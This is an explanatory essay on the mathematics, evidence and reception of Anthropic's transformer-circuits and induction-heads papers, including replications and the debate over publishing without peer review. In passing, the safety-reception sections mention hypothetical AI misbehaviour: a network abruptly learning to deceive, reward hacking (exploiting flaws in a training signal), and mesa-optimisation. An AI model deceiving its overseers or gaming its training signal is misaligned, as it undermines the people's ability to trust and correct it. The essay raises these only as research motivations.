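# How researchers received the transformer circuits and induction-head papers of 2021 and 2022

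## What the two papers claimed

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, much like turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Its early results came from networks that classify images. In December 2021 and March 2022, the AI company Anthropic published two long web articles that applied the approach to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and almost every large language model since. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (the framework paper), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the equations of very small transformers so that a reader could trace how each part affects the output. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (the induction-heads paper), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that one small circuit from those models, the induction head, might account for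 most of the learning that large language models do from their prompts.

The articles won admirers, especially among AI safety researchers, but also drew objections. Anthropic had published them without peer review, researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) disputed how much in them was new, and others doubted that findings from toy models would hold for real ones. Most of these disputes depend on exactly what the authors claimed, and for which models.

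### How a transformer predicts text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At each position it outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss at a position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 2.3 nats if it was one tenth.

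An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector, typically of 768 numbers in the framework paper's small models. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, where it stays unless a later layer subtracts it. An unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the final sum into logits.

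A standard transformer alternates between two types of layer. Attention layers contain attention heads, the only components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the model's parameters.

Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses both types. They left out MLP layers partly to focus on attention heads, which raised problems that the work on image networks had never met. They had also had much less success with MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of the work. They ignored bias terms and layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer) as well, but considered those omissions superficial.

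### Heads that add up

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as one large operation. The layer stacks the result vectors $r^h$ of all its heads into a single long vector and multiplies that by one output matrix. The framework paper cuts the output matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

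Each attention head adds its own output to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer, so researchers can study one head at a time without misrepresenting what the layer does. This is elementary algebra, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" disclaims novelty for most of its mathematics.

An attention head computes a query, $W_Q x_i$, from the residual stream vector $x_i$ at the current position. It also computes a key, $W_K x_j$, and a value, $W_V x_j$, from the vector $x_j$ at each position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for each position, and softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, which form the head's attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by $W_O^h$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

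The four matrices only ever act in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the weights, and only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head moves, and only through the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If one multiplies each product by the embedding and unembedding matrices, the result is a pair of tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

- The QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, gives for any two tokens the score with which the head at one attends to the other. It settles where the head attends.
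- The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives for any attended token the amount by which the head raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. It settles what the head copies.

For a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer, this is enough to write the whole computation in a form that a person can read. As a product of layers the model is

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\cdot\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\cdot(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

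The factor to the left of each $\otimes$ mixes information across positions, the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position, and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity, which changes nothing. Multiplying out gives what Elhage and colleagues call the path expansion:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

Every term is now a complete path from input tokens to output logits. The direct path, $W_U W_E$, skips the attention layer. It moves no information between positions, so it can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head contributes a term that links an earlier token, the current token and a predicted next token. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls this triple a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises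 the logit of "mind".

The expansion also revealed a fault in how heads store skip-trigrams. Each head uses two separate tables, one linking the earlier token with the current one and the other linking the earlier token with the prediction. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The group found that such errors were very common in the weights of their one-layer models.

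"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also found that most heads in one-layer models spend much of their capacity on copying, which means raising the probability of a token because it has already appeared. An eigenvalue test of the OV circuits classed 10 out of 12 heads in one model as copying heads, though the paper acknowledged that the test was imperfect. The paper claimed to fully understand such a model only in the sense that one can understand a giant linear regression. No algorithmic mystery remains, but a single expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, more than anyone can hold in their head.

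### The induction head

With a second attention layer, heads can build on each other's output. A later head reads from a residual stream to which earlier heads have already written, and it may pick up their output in its queries, its keys or its values. K-composition is the case of the keys: one head's output goes into the keys of a later head. In the two-layer model that the framework paper takes apart, K-composition with a single first-layer head was the only composition that seemed to matter, and it produced induction heads. (The authors later found a bug in the code behind that diagram. The corrected version has more composition in it, and two of the induction heads draw on an additional first-layer head, but the role of K-composition stands.)

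An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Both papers illustrate this with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the name "The Dursleys" recurs. The model splits the name into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When the text reaches "The D" for the second time, the right continuation is "urs".

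In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies the identity of that token into a separate part of the residual stream. Afterwards the stream holds the following:

| Position | The token itself | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| first "The" | The | (whatever preceded it) |
| first "D" | D | The |
| first "urs" | urs | D |
| first "leys" | leys | urs |
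| second "D" (current) | D | The |

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "D", and its keys from the right-hand column. The query matches the key at the first "urs", whose entry in that column is "D", but not the key at the first "D", whose entry is "The". So the head attends to "urs", one step past the earlier "D". Its OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "urs", and the model predicts "urs". Once "urs" has appeared, the same operation finds "leys", whose entry is "urs".

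A one-layer model can't do this. Its attention score between the current "D" and an earlier position depends only on the two tokens and their positions. At the first "urs", the residual stream contains "urs" and nothing about the token before it, so no choice of weights lets the head pick out the position after "D". An earlier head has to add the information about the previous token. One-layer models can manage a crude substitute in special cases. If the tokenizer has one token for " Ralph" with a leading space but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph", a head can learn to attend from "R" to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only for the particular tokens the model has memorised, whereas the induction head's rule works for any A and B.

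In the path expansion, K-composition adds a term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$ to the second-layer QK circuit. The identity $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves the query position unchanged, the previous-token pattern $A^{h_{-1}}$ shifts the key side by one, and the matrix $W$ gives a high score when the two tokens are the same. This predicts that $W$ and the OV circuit should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, which was true of all the induction heads in the model. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about word order are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the heads attend to the first token of the text and have no effect.

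Real induction heads are often more complicated than this. Many match on several preceding tokens instead of one. The Dursley paragraph shows why this might help. It contains both "Dursley" and "Dursleys", so matching only the last fragment may not settle the ending. The circuit can also be built in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues reported signs that in GPT-2 the first head copies the position of the earlier "D" and the second head shifts that position forward by one.

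"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" estimated that this approach could explain less than a third of a real language model's parameters, because MLP layers hold the other two thirds and many attention heads interact with them. The paper described its aim as gaining a foothold. It also said that large models contain many induction heads built from the same parts, and that these heads appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning in models of every size. The second paper, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", had to supply the evidence for this claim.

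### What the induction-heads paper set out to show

Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads might account for the "actual majority" of all in-context learning in large transformers. They say that in large models the same circuits complete patterns by resemblance as well as by literal repetition, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* is only similar to A and B\* to B. If A and A\* were the same word in two languages, for example, the head would translate.

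At the time, most researchers used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model does a task correctly after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly to mean that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near the start, because the model has more context. Their in-context learning score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, averaged over many texts. (The formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the score negative, but the discussion uses positive numbers.) They acknowledged that this measure doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. A high score doesn't establish that a model is good at few-shot learning.

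"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also changed the definition of an induction head. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" had used the term for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms, backed by an analysis of the weights. That analysis is far harder in large models with MLP layers, so the second paper defines the heads by behaviour alone. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random text rules out heads that merely attend to plausible-looking words. These behavioural scores agreed well with measurements on the weights in small attention-only models, but a head in a large model can qualify without anyone having traced its circuit.

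The evidence came from 34 transformers, each trained once, and more than 50,000 ablations, in which the researchers removed one attention head and measured what the model could no longer do. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLP layers, and the group saved 200 snapshots of each during training. The "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40, with only 14 or 15 snapshots each.

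### Six arguments

The paper's argument starts from several changes that happen together early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the in-context learning score jumps in every model with more than one layer, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In terms of probability, the model's advantage at the 500th token over the 50th grows from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5. After that, the score stays nearly constant and is nearly the same across model sizes. Induction heads form in the same window, and the loss curve shows a visible bump, the only stretch of training where it isn't convex. Olsson and colleagues call this period the phase change. The one-layer model shows no bump, forms no induction heads and never gains much in-context learning.

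Predictions for individual tokens change as they would if copying caused the jump. In the Harry Potter paragraph, the model gets sharply better during the phase change at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" and the model now predicts it there too.

The researchers looked for outside causes of the phase change. Small models trained only on books also went through it, and a scheduled cut in weight decay (a training setting that shrinks the weights) came too late to explain it. They also dismissed the learning-rate schedule, but the evidence for this is less clear, because the small models' phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion.

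Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, and the paper suggests a plausible one. Perhaps the phase change is when a model first learns to compose layers. Many other mechanisms that need composition would then appear at the same time as induction heads, and they could account for much of the in-context learning. With only 15 snapshots of a large model, a coincidence in timing is also less surprising. The mechanism may also change while the in-context learning score stays constant, because predictions at the 50th token keep improving, which makes the same gap between them and later predictions harder to maintain. The authors considered their argument stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

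To get beyond correlation they altered the architecture. If an induction head needs a second layer only because its keys must contain the previous token, then a model that gets this information for free should need only one. In the "smeared key" models, each head $h$ mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before:

$$k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

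Here $\alpha^h$ is a number the head learns during training, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is small, the key at "urs" consists mostly of the key of "D", so a query from a later "D" will match it without an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the jump, it should now occur in one-layer models. If they are one major cause among several, part of the improvement should come early and the rest when the jump occurred before.

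The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its unmodified counterpart. This supports the paper's limited conclusion that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models may have additional mechanisms, and the paper presents smeared-key models of only one and two layers.

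The authors considered the ablations by far their strongest evidence. They ran each small model once and recorded all attention patterns. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head held to its recorded pattern. Freezing the patterns isolates what a head contributes directly to the output. It also means that removing a previous-token head leaves the induction heads attending where they did before, so the method measures the contribution of the induction heads but misses the previous-token head's role in guiding their attention.

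In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. Results were similar in small models with MLP layers, but they are harder to interpret because removing a head can disrupt the MLP layers that depend on it, so the damage doesn't measure the head's own importance. There are no ablations for the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads and each test on them takes more compute, so the total compute needed grows faster than model size.

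For large models, the paper instead gives examples. In the 40-layer model, the group found three heads that pass the behavioural test on random text and also do something recognisable on real or structured text. One copies repeated passages. Another, in layer 7, attends to the matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. It scored only 0.20 for copying, and the group guessed that later layers process its output further.

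The most striking head worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple pineapple: 3", where the digit stands for one of four combinations (month or colour, followed by animal or fruit). At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but has the wrong pattern. The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage and in layer 26 in another. Three chosen heads make it plausible that induction heads do sophisticated work, but they can't show what fraction of in-context learning such heads perform.

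The remaining two arguments rely more on reasoning than on data. One starts from the mechanism. An induction head is in effect a nearest-neighbour lookup over the prompt, and nearest-neighbour methods improve with more examples, so the heads must contribute something to in-context learning wherever they exist. The heads also match vectors, which suggests how they could generalise. If earlier layers give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, the circuit that copies words will also translate them. Olsson and colleagues hadn't reverse-engineered a head that does this, and couldn't yet do so in models with MLP layers.

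The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both go through the same phase change, and their measurements look alike throughout, so anyone who thinks the mechanism differs at scale has to explain where the change occurs and why no measurement shows it. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" answers that larger models have more heads and so have room for other forms of composition. Above some size, these could together matter more than the induction heads, and if they formed in the same window, the curves would look the same.

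### How the authors graded their evidence

The paper attaches a grade to each argument, separately for three classes of model. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
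| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |
| Examples of abstract heads | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Extrapolation from small models | No grade | No grade | Analogy |
| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

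*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* rates its overall evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, as strong and causal for both classes of small model. It rates the evidence for large models as medium, and describes it as correlational and mechanistic.

The "medium" rating for the majority claim in large models, which are the models the thesis is about, rests only on the coincidence in training, since everything else in that column is rated "weak" or lower. Olsson and colleagues called the case circumstantial and listed published results that fit it poorly. In one of these, an experiment by O'Connor and Andreas, deleting every word except the nouns from the context could improve a retrained model's predictions. They published anyway because they expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted a norm of reporting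 it before it was conclusive.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was also motivated by safety. In-context learning means that a model's behaviour can change after training has ended, and some safety researchers suspected that it might rely on mesa-optimisation, a hypothetical optimisation process that a model develops internally without its developers intending it. The lookup-and-copy circuit of an induction head is far simpler. The paper reported that induction heads appeared to be the primary mechanism for in-context learning, at least in small models, and that its authors had seen no evidence of mesa-optimisers. It went online with comments from two outside researchers who had already found induction heads in other models.

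## First responses from AI safety researchers, 2021 to 2022

On 22 December 2021, the day Anthropic published the framework paper, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger recommended it on the Alignment Forum, whose posts also appear on the larger forum LessWrong. In *Transformer Circuits*, Hubinger (2021) called it "clearly the most exciting progress" in interpretability since Circuits, a series of articles that had reverse-engineered parts of an image network. Many readers approved of the post, but few discussed the work there; LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML and AI)* index lists the post with 144 points and four comments.

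Hubinger already knew the project well. Elhage and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback, and his earlier link post, *Zoom In*, had recommended the article that introduced Circuits. He didn't work at Anthropic when he praised the framework paper, but a year later, in January 2023, he posted "Why I'm joining Anthropic", listed in LessWrong's *Anthropic (org)* index. His post praising the paper is good evidence of what safety researchers hoped to get from the work, but weaker evidence that the findings were right.

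### What Hubinger valued and what he questioned

Anthropic released a series of YouTube videos with the paper, and Hubinger watched all of them before writing his post. One of the paper's authors commented under it that the paper covered roughly the first half of the videos and that a second paper would cover the rest. So Hubinger was also responding to the main claims of the induction-heads paper, eleven weeks before Anthropic published the written evidence for them.

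He thought the work stood out as an attempt to find the mechanisms inside a model. He contrasted it with tools that help people predict what a model will do, whose output needn't correspond to anything the model is doing. For example, highlighting the words in a prompt that seem to matter for an answer might help people guess the model's next answer, even if the model computes its answers in some quite different way. The description of an induction head, by contrast, makes specific claims about weights and attention patterns that other researchers can check. For safety, the difference matters most when two models behave alike in every test but for different reasons, because a tool fitted to their behaviour can't distinguish them.

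Hubinger found the "induction bump", a visible bump in the loss curve during the phase change, even more fascinating. To his knowledge, nobody had previously given a detailed, circuit-level account of an abrupt change during training. Many of safety researchers' explanations of how a network might become dangerous, for example by learning to deceive, rely on such changes. He thought the bump suggested that other abrupt changes might go unnoticed in future training runs, or might already have gone unnoticed in existing models, since this one was easy to miss until researchers broke the loss down by individual token.

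Olsson and colleagues later gave a similar reason for studying the phase change closely. Their example was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training signal instead of doing the intended task, and which can also emerge abruptly. But the fact that a model suddenly learns to copy from its context shows only that some abilities emerge this way, not that deception would. Hubinger claimed only that the bump was suggestive.

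He was less satisfied with induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning (he called it "meta-learning"). In his view they mostly led to a large open question, which was how such simple parts could combine to produce the more complex learning seen in large models. He offered three ways into it:

- Is a model built only from many layers of induction heads Turing complete, which means able in principle to carry out any computation?
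- Do induction heads explain why language models often get stuck in loops? The idea is natural, since an induction head makes a repeated phrase more likely to continue, and every further repetition gives it another copy to match.
- The videos described a neuron that looks for "an" and deals with whether a vowel or a consonant should come next. It seemed to learn from context when to expect each, instead of only reacting to fixed "an" tokens. Could induction alone produce that?

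Hubinger asked what several layers of induction heads could compute together. The induction-heads paper proposes that a single head can match by resemblance, which might explain a head that translates but doesn't settle his question. He also found it hard to believe that large models gain no more from context than small ones after the phase change, a doubt that later led to a separate dispute.

The strongest praise came from a commenter with the username A Ray, who wrote under Hubinger's post that the paper was "head-and-shoulders, the best language model interpretability work to date". A Ray called the comment a first impression, with more detailed thoughts to follow, and praised the thoroughness of the theory and its combination with detailed, real examples. A Ray also suggested studying which circuits form in Sandwich Transformers, models whose attention and feed-forward (MLP) layers are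 reordered so that they don't strictly alternate. This would have been a useful test of the framework, in which a head can build only on what earlier layers have written.

Another commenter wondered whether the insights could lead to models that are easier to interpret than transformers, and suggested giving a model named slots, somewhat like a processor's registers, for roles such as subject and verb. Researchers would then always know where to look for a given piece of information, whereas a transformer assigns such roles implicitly and they may be anywhere in its weights. The other two of the four comments were the author's note about the second paper and, in March, a link to Catherine Olsson's Twitter announcement of it. No commenter questioned the findings.

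### Little commentary in early 2022

The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI alignment research, was an obvious place for a more considered assessment, since it usually summarized a paper and then gave Shah's opinion. It had covered the Circuits articles on image networks at least twice. But its podcast edition released *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), on disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists", on 23 January, and did not release the next issue, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), until 5 July. The induction-heads paper appeared between the two issues. Shah explained on the podcast that he had been very busy and was a bit tired of writing the newsletter.

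Quintin Pope of Oregon State University scheduled "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" for a Friday reading group on the evening of its release, 8 March 2022. Pope (2022) wrote in the invitation that the authors proposed induction heads as a specific mechanism for in-context learning and used different approaches to argue that these heads account for most of it. He added that the authors "find no evidence of mesa optimization contributing to in-context learning".

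This is a fair summary for an email, but it is more confident than the paper. Olsson and colleagues wrote that induction heads *might* account for the majority of in-context learning, and they rated their evidence for large models as medium and correlational. They saw no sign of mesa-optimisers, but they were studying something else and reported no experiment designed to detect them. A simpler candidate mechanism makes the mesa-optimisation hypothesis less necessary but doesn't rule it out.

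### How clear the papers were

The early praise is limited evidence that the papers were clearly written. Hubinger sent his readers to Chris Olah's video to learn what an induction head is and to Olsson's video to learn about the bump. He declined to explain the bump himself because her video did "such a good job". A Ray admired the framework paper for its thoroughness, which doesn't show that it was easy to read.

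Neel Nanda, who worked on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* at Anthropic and later left the company, found the paper hard to read. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he calls it the coolest paper he ever had the privilege of working on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". The walkthrough is a three-hour recording of him reading the paper and commenting on which parts he considered under-appreciated, which were a bit of a waste of time, and which he thought did or didn't replicate. He stressed that these were his personal views and that his co-authors might not agree with any of them.

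Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, posted an explainer called *Understanding the tensor product formulation in Transformer Circuits* on 24 December 2021, two days after *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* came out. He wrote it for himself as he was on release day, when he didn't see why the paper's formula for attention was true. He said he had "basically forgotten all I ever knew about tensor products" (Lieberum, 2021).

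The formula in question says that an attention head turns the residual stream $x$ into $(A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$. To see why, write the stream as $x = \sum_j e_j \otimes x_j$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $e_j$ is a label for that position. In a tensor product, the left factor acts on the label and the right factor acts on the vector:

$$(A \otimes W_{OV}) \sum_j e_j \otimes x_j \;=\; \sum_j (A e_j) \otimes (W_{OV}\, x_j) \;=\; \sum_i e_i \otimes \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j\Big)$$

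The expression in the last bracket is what the head adds at position $i$, the familiar attention-weighted sum. The same rule gives $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$, and this is all one needs to get from the layered form of a one-layer model to its path expansion:

$$(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)(A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) \;=\; A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

Readers need to know the rule to follow the paper's central derivation, which they can then check in two lines. The rule is easy to get wrong, though. Lieberum had to fix his own derivation after a discussion in the comments.

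New explainers were still appearing in 2023. LessWrong's *Transformer Circuits* index lists one by Felix Hofstätter from April that works through the framework by example, an analogy for understanding transformers by Callum McDougall from May, and a guide to graphical tensor notation by Jordan Taylor from October. Taylor redraws some of the framework's equations as diagrams, which make it easier to see which operation acts on what, and builds an induction head in the same notation.

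The induction-heads paper got similar treatment in November 2022, when Nanda and Charles Frye, who taught at Full Stack Deep Learning, released a video of themselves reading it together. *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Nanda and Frye, 2022) was aimed at people who hadn't read the paper, but Nanda and Frye expected viewers to get more out of the video if they already knew the framework paper. They got only partway through and planned a second part. By February 2023, when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda was doing independent research and producing resources to help build the field.

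People write explainers for work they consider both valuable and hard to follow, so these posts support both the praise and the complaint. They were written by readers who persisted, so they don't show how many gave up. Some evidence also suggests that the difficulty lay more in the presentation than in the ideas. Chris McCormick, who writes machine-learning tutorials, arrived at similar ideas on his own and briefly thought he had made a big discovery, until he found that mechanistic interpretability researchers already knew them well. McCormick (2025) recommends rewriting the attention equations this way because it gives a better mental model of transformers, though it makes the computation less efficient. He couldn't believe he hadn't heard of the ideas before, more than three years after the framework paper.

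### Two outside replications

Comments by two outside researchers, Adam Scherlis and Tom Lieberum, accompanied the induction-heads paper. The authors had invited people who were already investigating induction heads, a practice they took from the Circuits articles and an experiment at the journal Distill. Critics would later compare this practice with peer review. Scherlis and Lieberum checked whether induction heads exist and behave as described, but did not measure how much in-context learning the heads are responsible for.

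Scherlis worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had begun to study language models partly because of Anthropic's work. His group examined two-layer attention-only transformers, the same kind of toy model that Elhage and colleagues had analysed. Induction heads appeared reliably in the second layer, with previous-token heads in the first, and there was often one of each.

Redwood then tested how well the simple description of each head captures what the head really does. The researchers took a trained model and overwrote one head's attention scores with an idealised version written by hand. They compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head altogether. If $L$ stands for the loss of the model in each condition, the share recovered is

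$$\frac{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 100% means that the model predicts text as well with the idealised head as with the real one. A value of 0% means that the idealised head is no better than having no head there at all. Scherlis's comment in Olsson and colleagues reports these results:

| Head | Idealised rule for where it attends | Loss difference recovered |
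|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Always the token just before | 99% |
| Induction head | The first token of the text, and exact [A][B] … [A] matches | About 65% |
| Induction head | The same, plus matches on two tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C] | About 75% |

Suppose, for illustration, that the original model has a loss of 3.00 nats and that removing either head raises it to 3.20. Replacing the previous-token head with an idealised version would give a loss of 3.002, almost the same as the original. Replacing the induction head would give 3.07 with the simplest idealised version and 3.05 with the two-token rule. Each percentage in the table is a share of what that particular head contributes, so the table doesn't show which head matters more to the model.

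The 99% figure strongly supports the description of the previous-token head. The figures for the induction head show that exact matching explains most of its contribution in these models, but about a quarter remains unexplained. Longer matches or matches between similar words could account for some of that. The crudeness of the substitute could also contribute, because a handwritten rule also has to set how strongly the head attends to each match, and a poor choice would raise the loss even if the basic idea were right.

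The test also has limits that apply to both heads. It changes only where a head attends, not its OV circuit. It compares average losses, so a substitute that does too well on some tokens and too badly on others can still score highly. Redwood later developed a stricter method, called causal scrubbing, and applied it to induction heads as well.

Scherlis's group also examined the weights and found, as Elhage and colleagues had, that K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The QK matrix takes what the previous-token head has copied into a separate subspace and maps it back into the usual token embedding. The OV circuit copies tokens, with some fuzzy matching between tokens of similar meaning. This fuzzy matching modestly supports the idea that induction heads can work by resemblance, although matching single tokens in a two-layer model is much simpler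 than translating sentences. The group also catalogued a few other kinds of head, including heads that implement skip-trigrams.

Lieberum looked for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available language models that Anthropic hadn't trained. He applied the induction-heads paper's behavioural criterion (prefix matching and copying), using computing resources from the research group EleutherAI. He found what he called potential induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Olsson and colleagues saw a related pattern in their own models, where induction heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models but mostly before the halfway point in models with 24 and 40 layers.

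Lieberum named two clear examples of induction heads, head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. He gave both models a long prompt that contained the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice. In both heads, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. He also published an interactive tool that let anyone inspect every head in these models on the same prompt.

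Ordinary prose is a weaker test than the random tokens in the paper's definition, but a head that only selected plausible words would be unlikely to pick out the exact next token almost every time. The test shows that heads with the right behaviour exist in large public models with MLP layers, but it can't establish how they work internally, including whether they use the two-head circuit from the toy models.

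Lieberum also disagreed, on a smaller point, with the paper's speculation about how much context a model needs before induction heads can form. He had already found that models easily learn induction on a synthetic dataset with a context of only four tokens, just long enough for one complete instance of the pattern, [A][B][A][B]. He concluded that the minimum length is generally a property of the data and not of the model, because it depends on how useful induction is for predicting that data. He found the question intriguing as one about language statistics, but wasn't sure that answering it would do much for interpretability.

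## Objections to publishing on the web without peer review

Both papers appeared on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website of long interactive articles by the company's interpretability researchers, without first going through a journal or conference. The researchers explain there that they would previously have submitted such work to Distill, an online machine-learning journal, but it had gone on hiatus. They instead followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had built websites for his projects.

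### The journal they would have used

The journal Distill had published the Circuits articles on image networks. Its founders hoped a journal could make explanations, visualisations and interactive articles count as real scientific publications. Its peer review was unusually open. Referees worked in the issue tracker of each article's GitHub repository, according to an editorial (Distill, 2018). Distill's instructions to authors say that the journal made the repository public when the article came out, so anyone could read the reviews of published work.

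The journal Distill went on hiatus on 2 July 2021, less than six months before the framework paper was published. Chris Olah, who led the work on that paper, drafted the notice with three colleagues (Distill 2021). The volunteers who ran the journal were burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, helping with diagrams and prose, and then had to accept or reject the work of people they had been coaching. Critics accused the journal of promoting its own editors, who wrote a fair share of its articles. To avoid this criticism, it had turned away several editors' articles that it thought valuable. Journal status also made little difference to how institutions treated the articles, since those open to unusual formats took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and it didn't persuade conservative ones.

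The editors also made a general case for self-publication, the nearest thing to a written defence of what Anthropic did that December. They granted that peer review can stop misinformation and irreproducible results, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, but they doubted that journals were a good way to achieve this. They argued that most papers have only a handful of readers, the same people journals ask to referee them, and that referees are overworked and don't share the authors' wish to move quickly. When authors ask colleagues for comments instead, they have a strong reason to arrange the review quickly, and the colleagues try to improve the paper rather than decide whether it should be published.

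This argument rests on the editors' experience, and they gave no figures on how many errors either kind of review catches. A colleague who wants to help "someone they know" is not independent. The editors also suspected that review would catch more if reviewers concentrated on important and controversial papers. A paper proposing that one small circuit explains most in-context learning would have been a good candidate for that kind of review.

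### Who read the papers first

Elhage and colleagues thank Martin Wattenberg, Vladimir Mikulik, Jeff Wu, Evan Hubinger and Peter Hase for detailed feedback on the framework paper. Olsson and colleagues thank fourteen people for feedback on the induction-heads paper, including Wattenberg and Hubinger again, Percy Liang of Stanford and Aleksander Madry of MIT. A conference paper typically gets three or four referees, and few authors could expect reviewers as strong as these.

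But the authors chose these readers, none of whom could reject the paper, and their comments remain private. Outsiders can't tell what Liang or Madry objected to or whether the authors changed anything in response, and the acknowledgement doesn't mean that either of them endorsed the paper. Distill was more open in this respect, because anyone could look up what its referees had written.

The public part of the process began at publication. The induction-heads paper included the invited comments by Scherlis and Lieberum, who had replicated some of its findings, and has a change log for later edits. The framework paper credits three readers with reporting broken links and typos in the paper and its exercises. A conference paper would normally have stayed unchanged after publication, but Olah later added a correction to the framework paper, discussed below, and a summary of follow-up research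 up to February 2023. The summary begins with the paper's biggest weakness, its lack of progress on MLP layers, and lists work by outsiders who had proposed alternatives to Anthropic's explanation of why those layers are hard to read.

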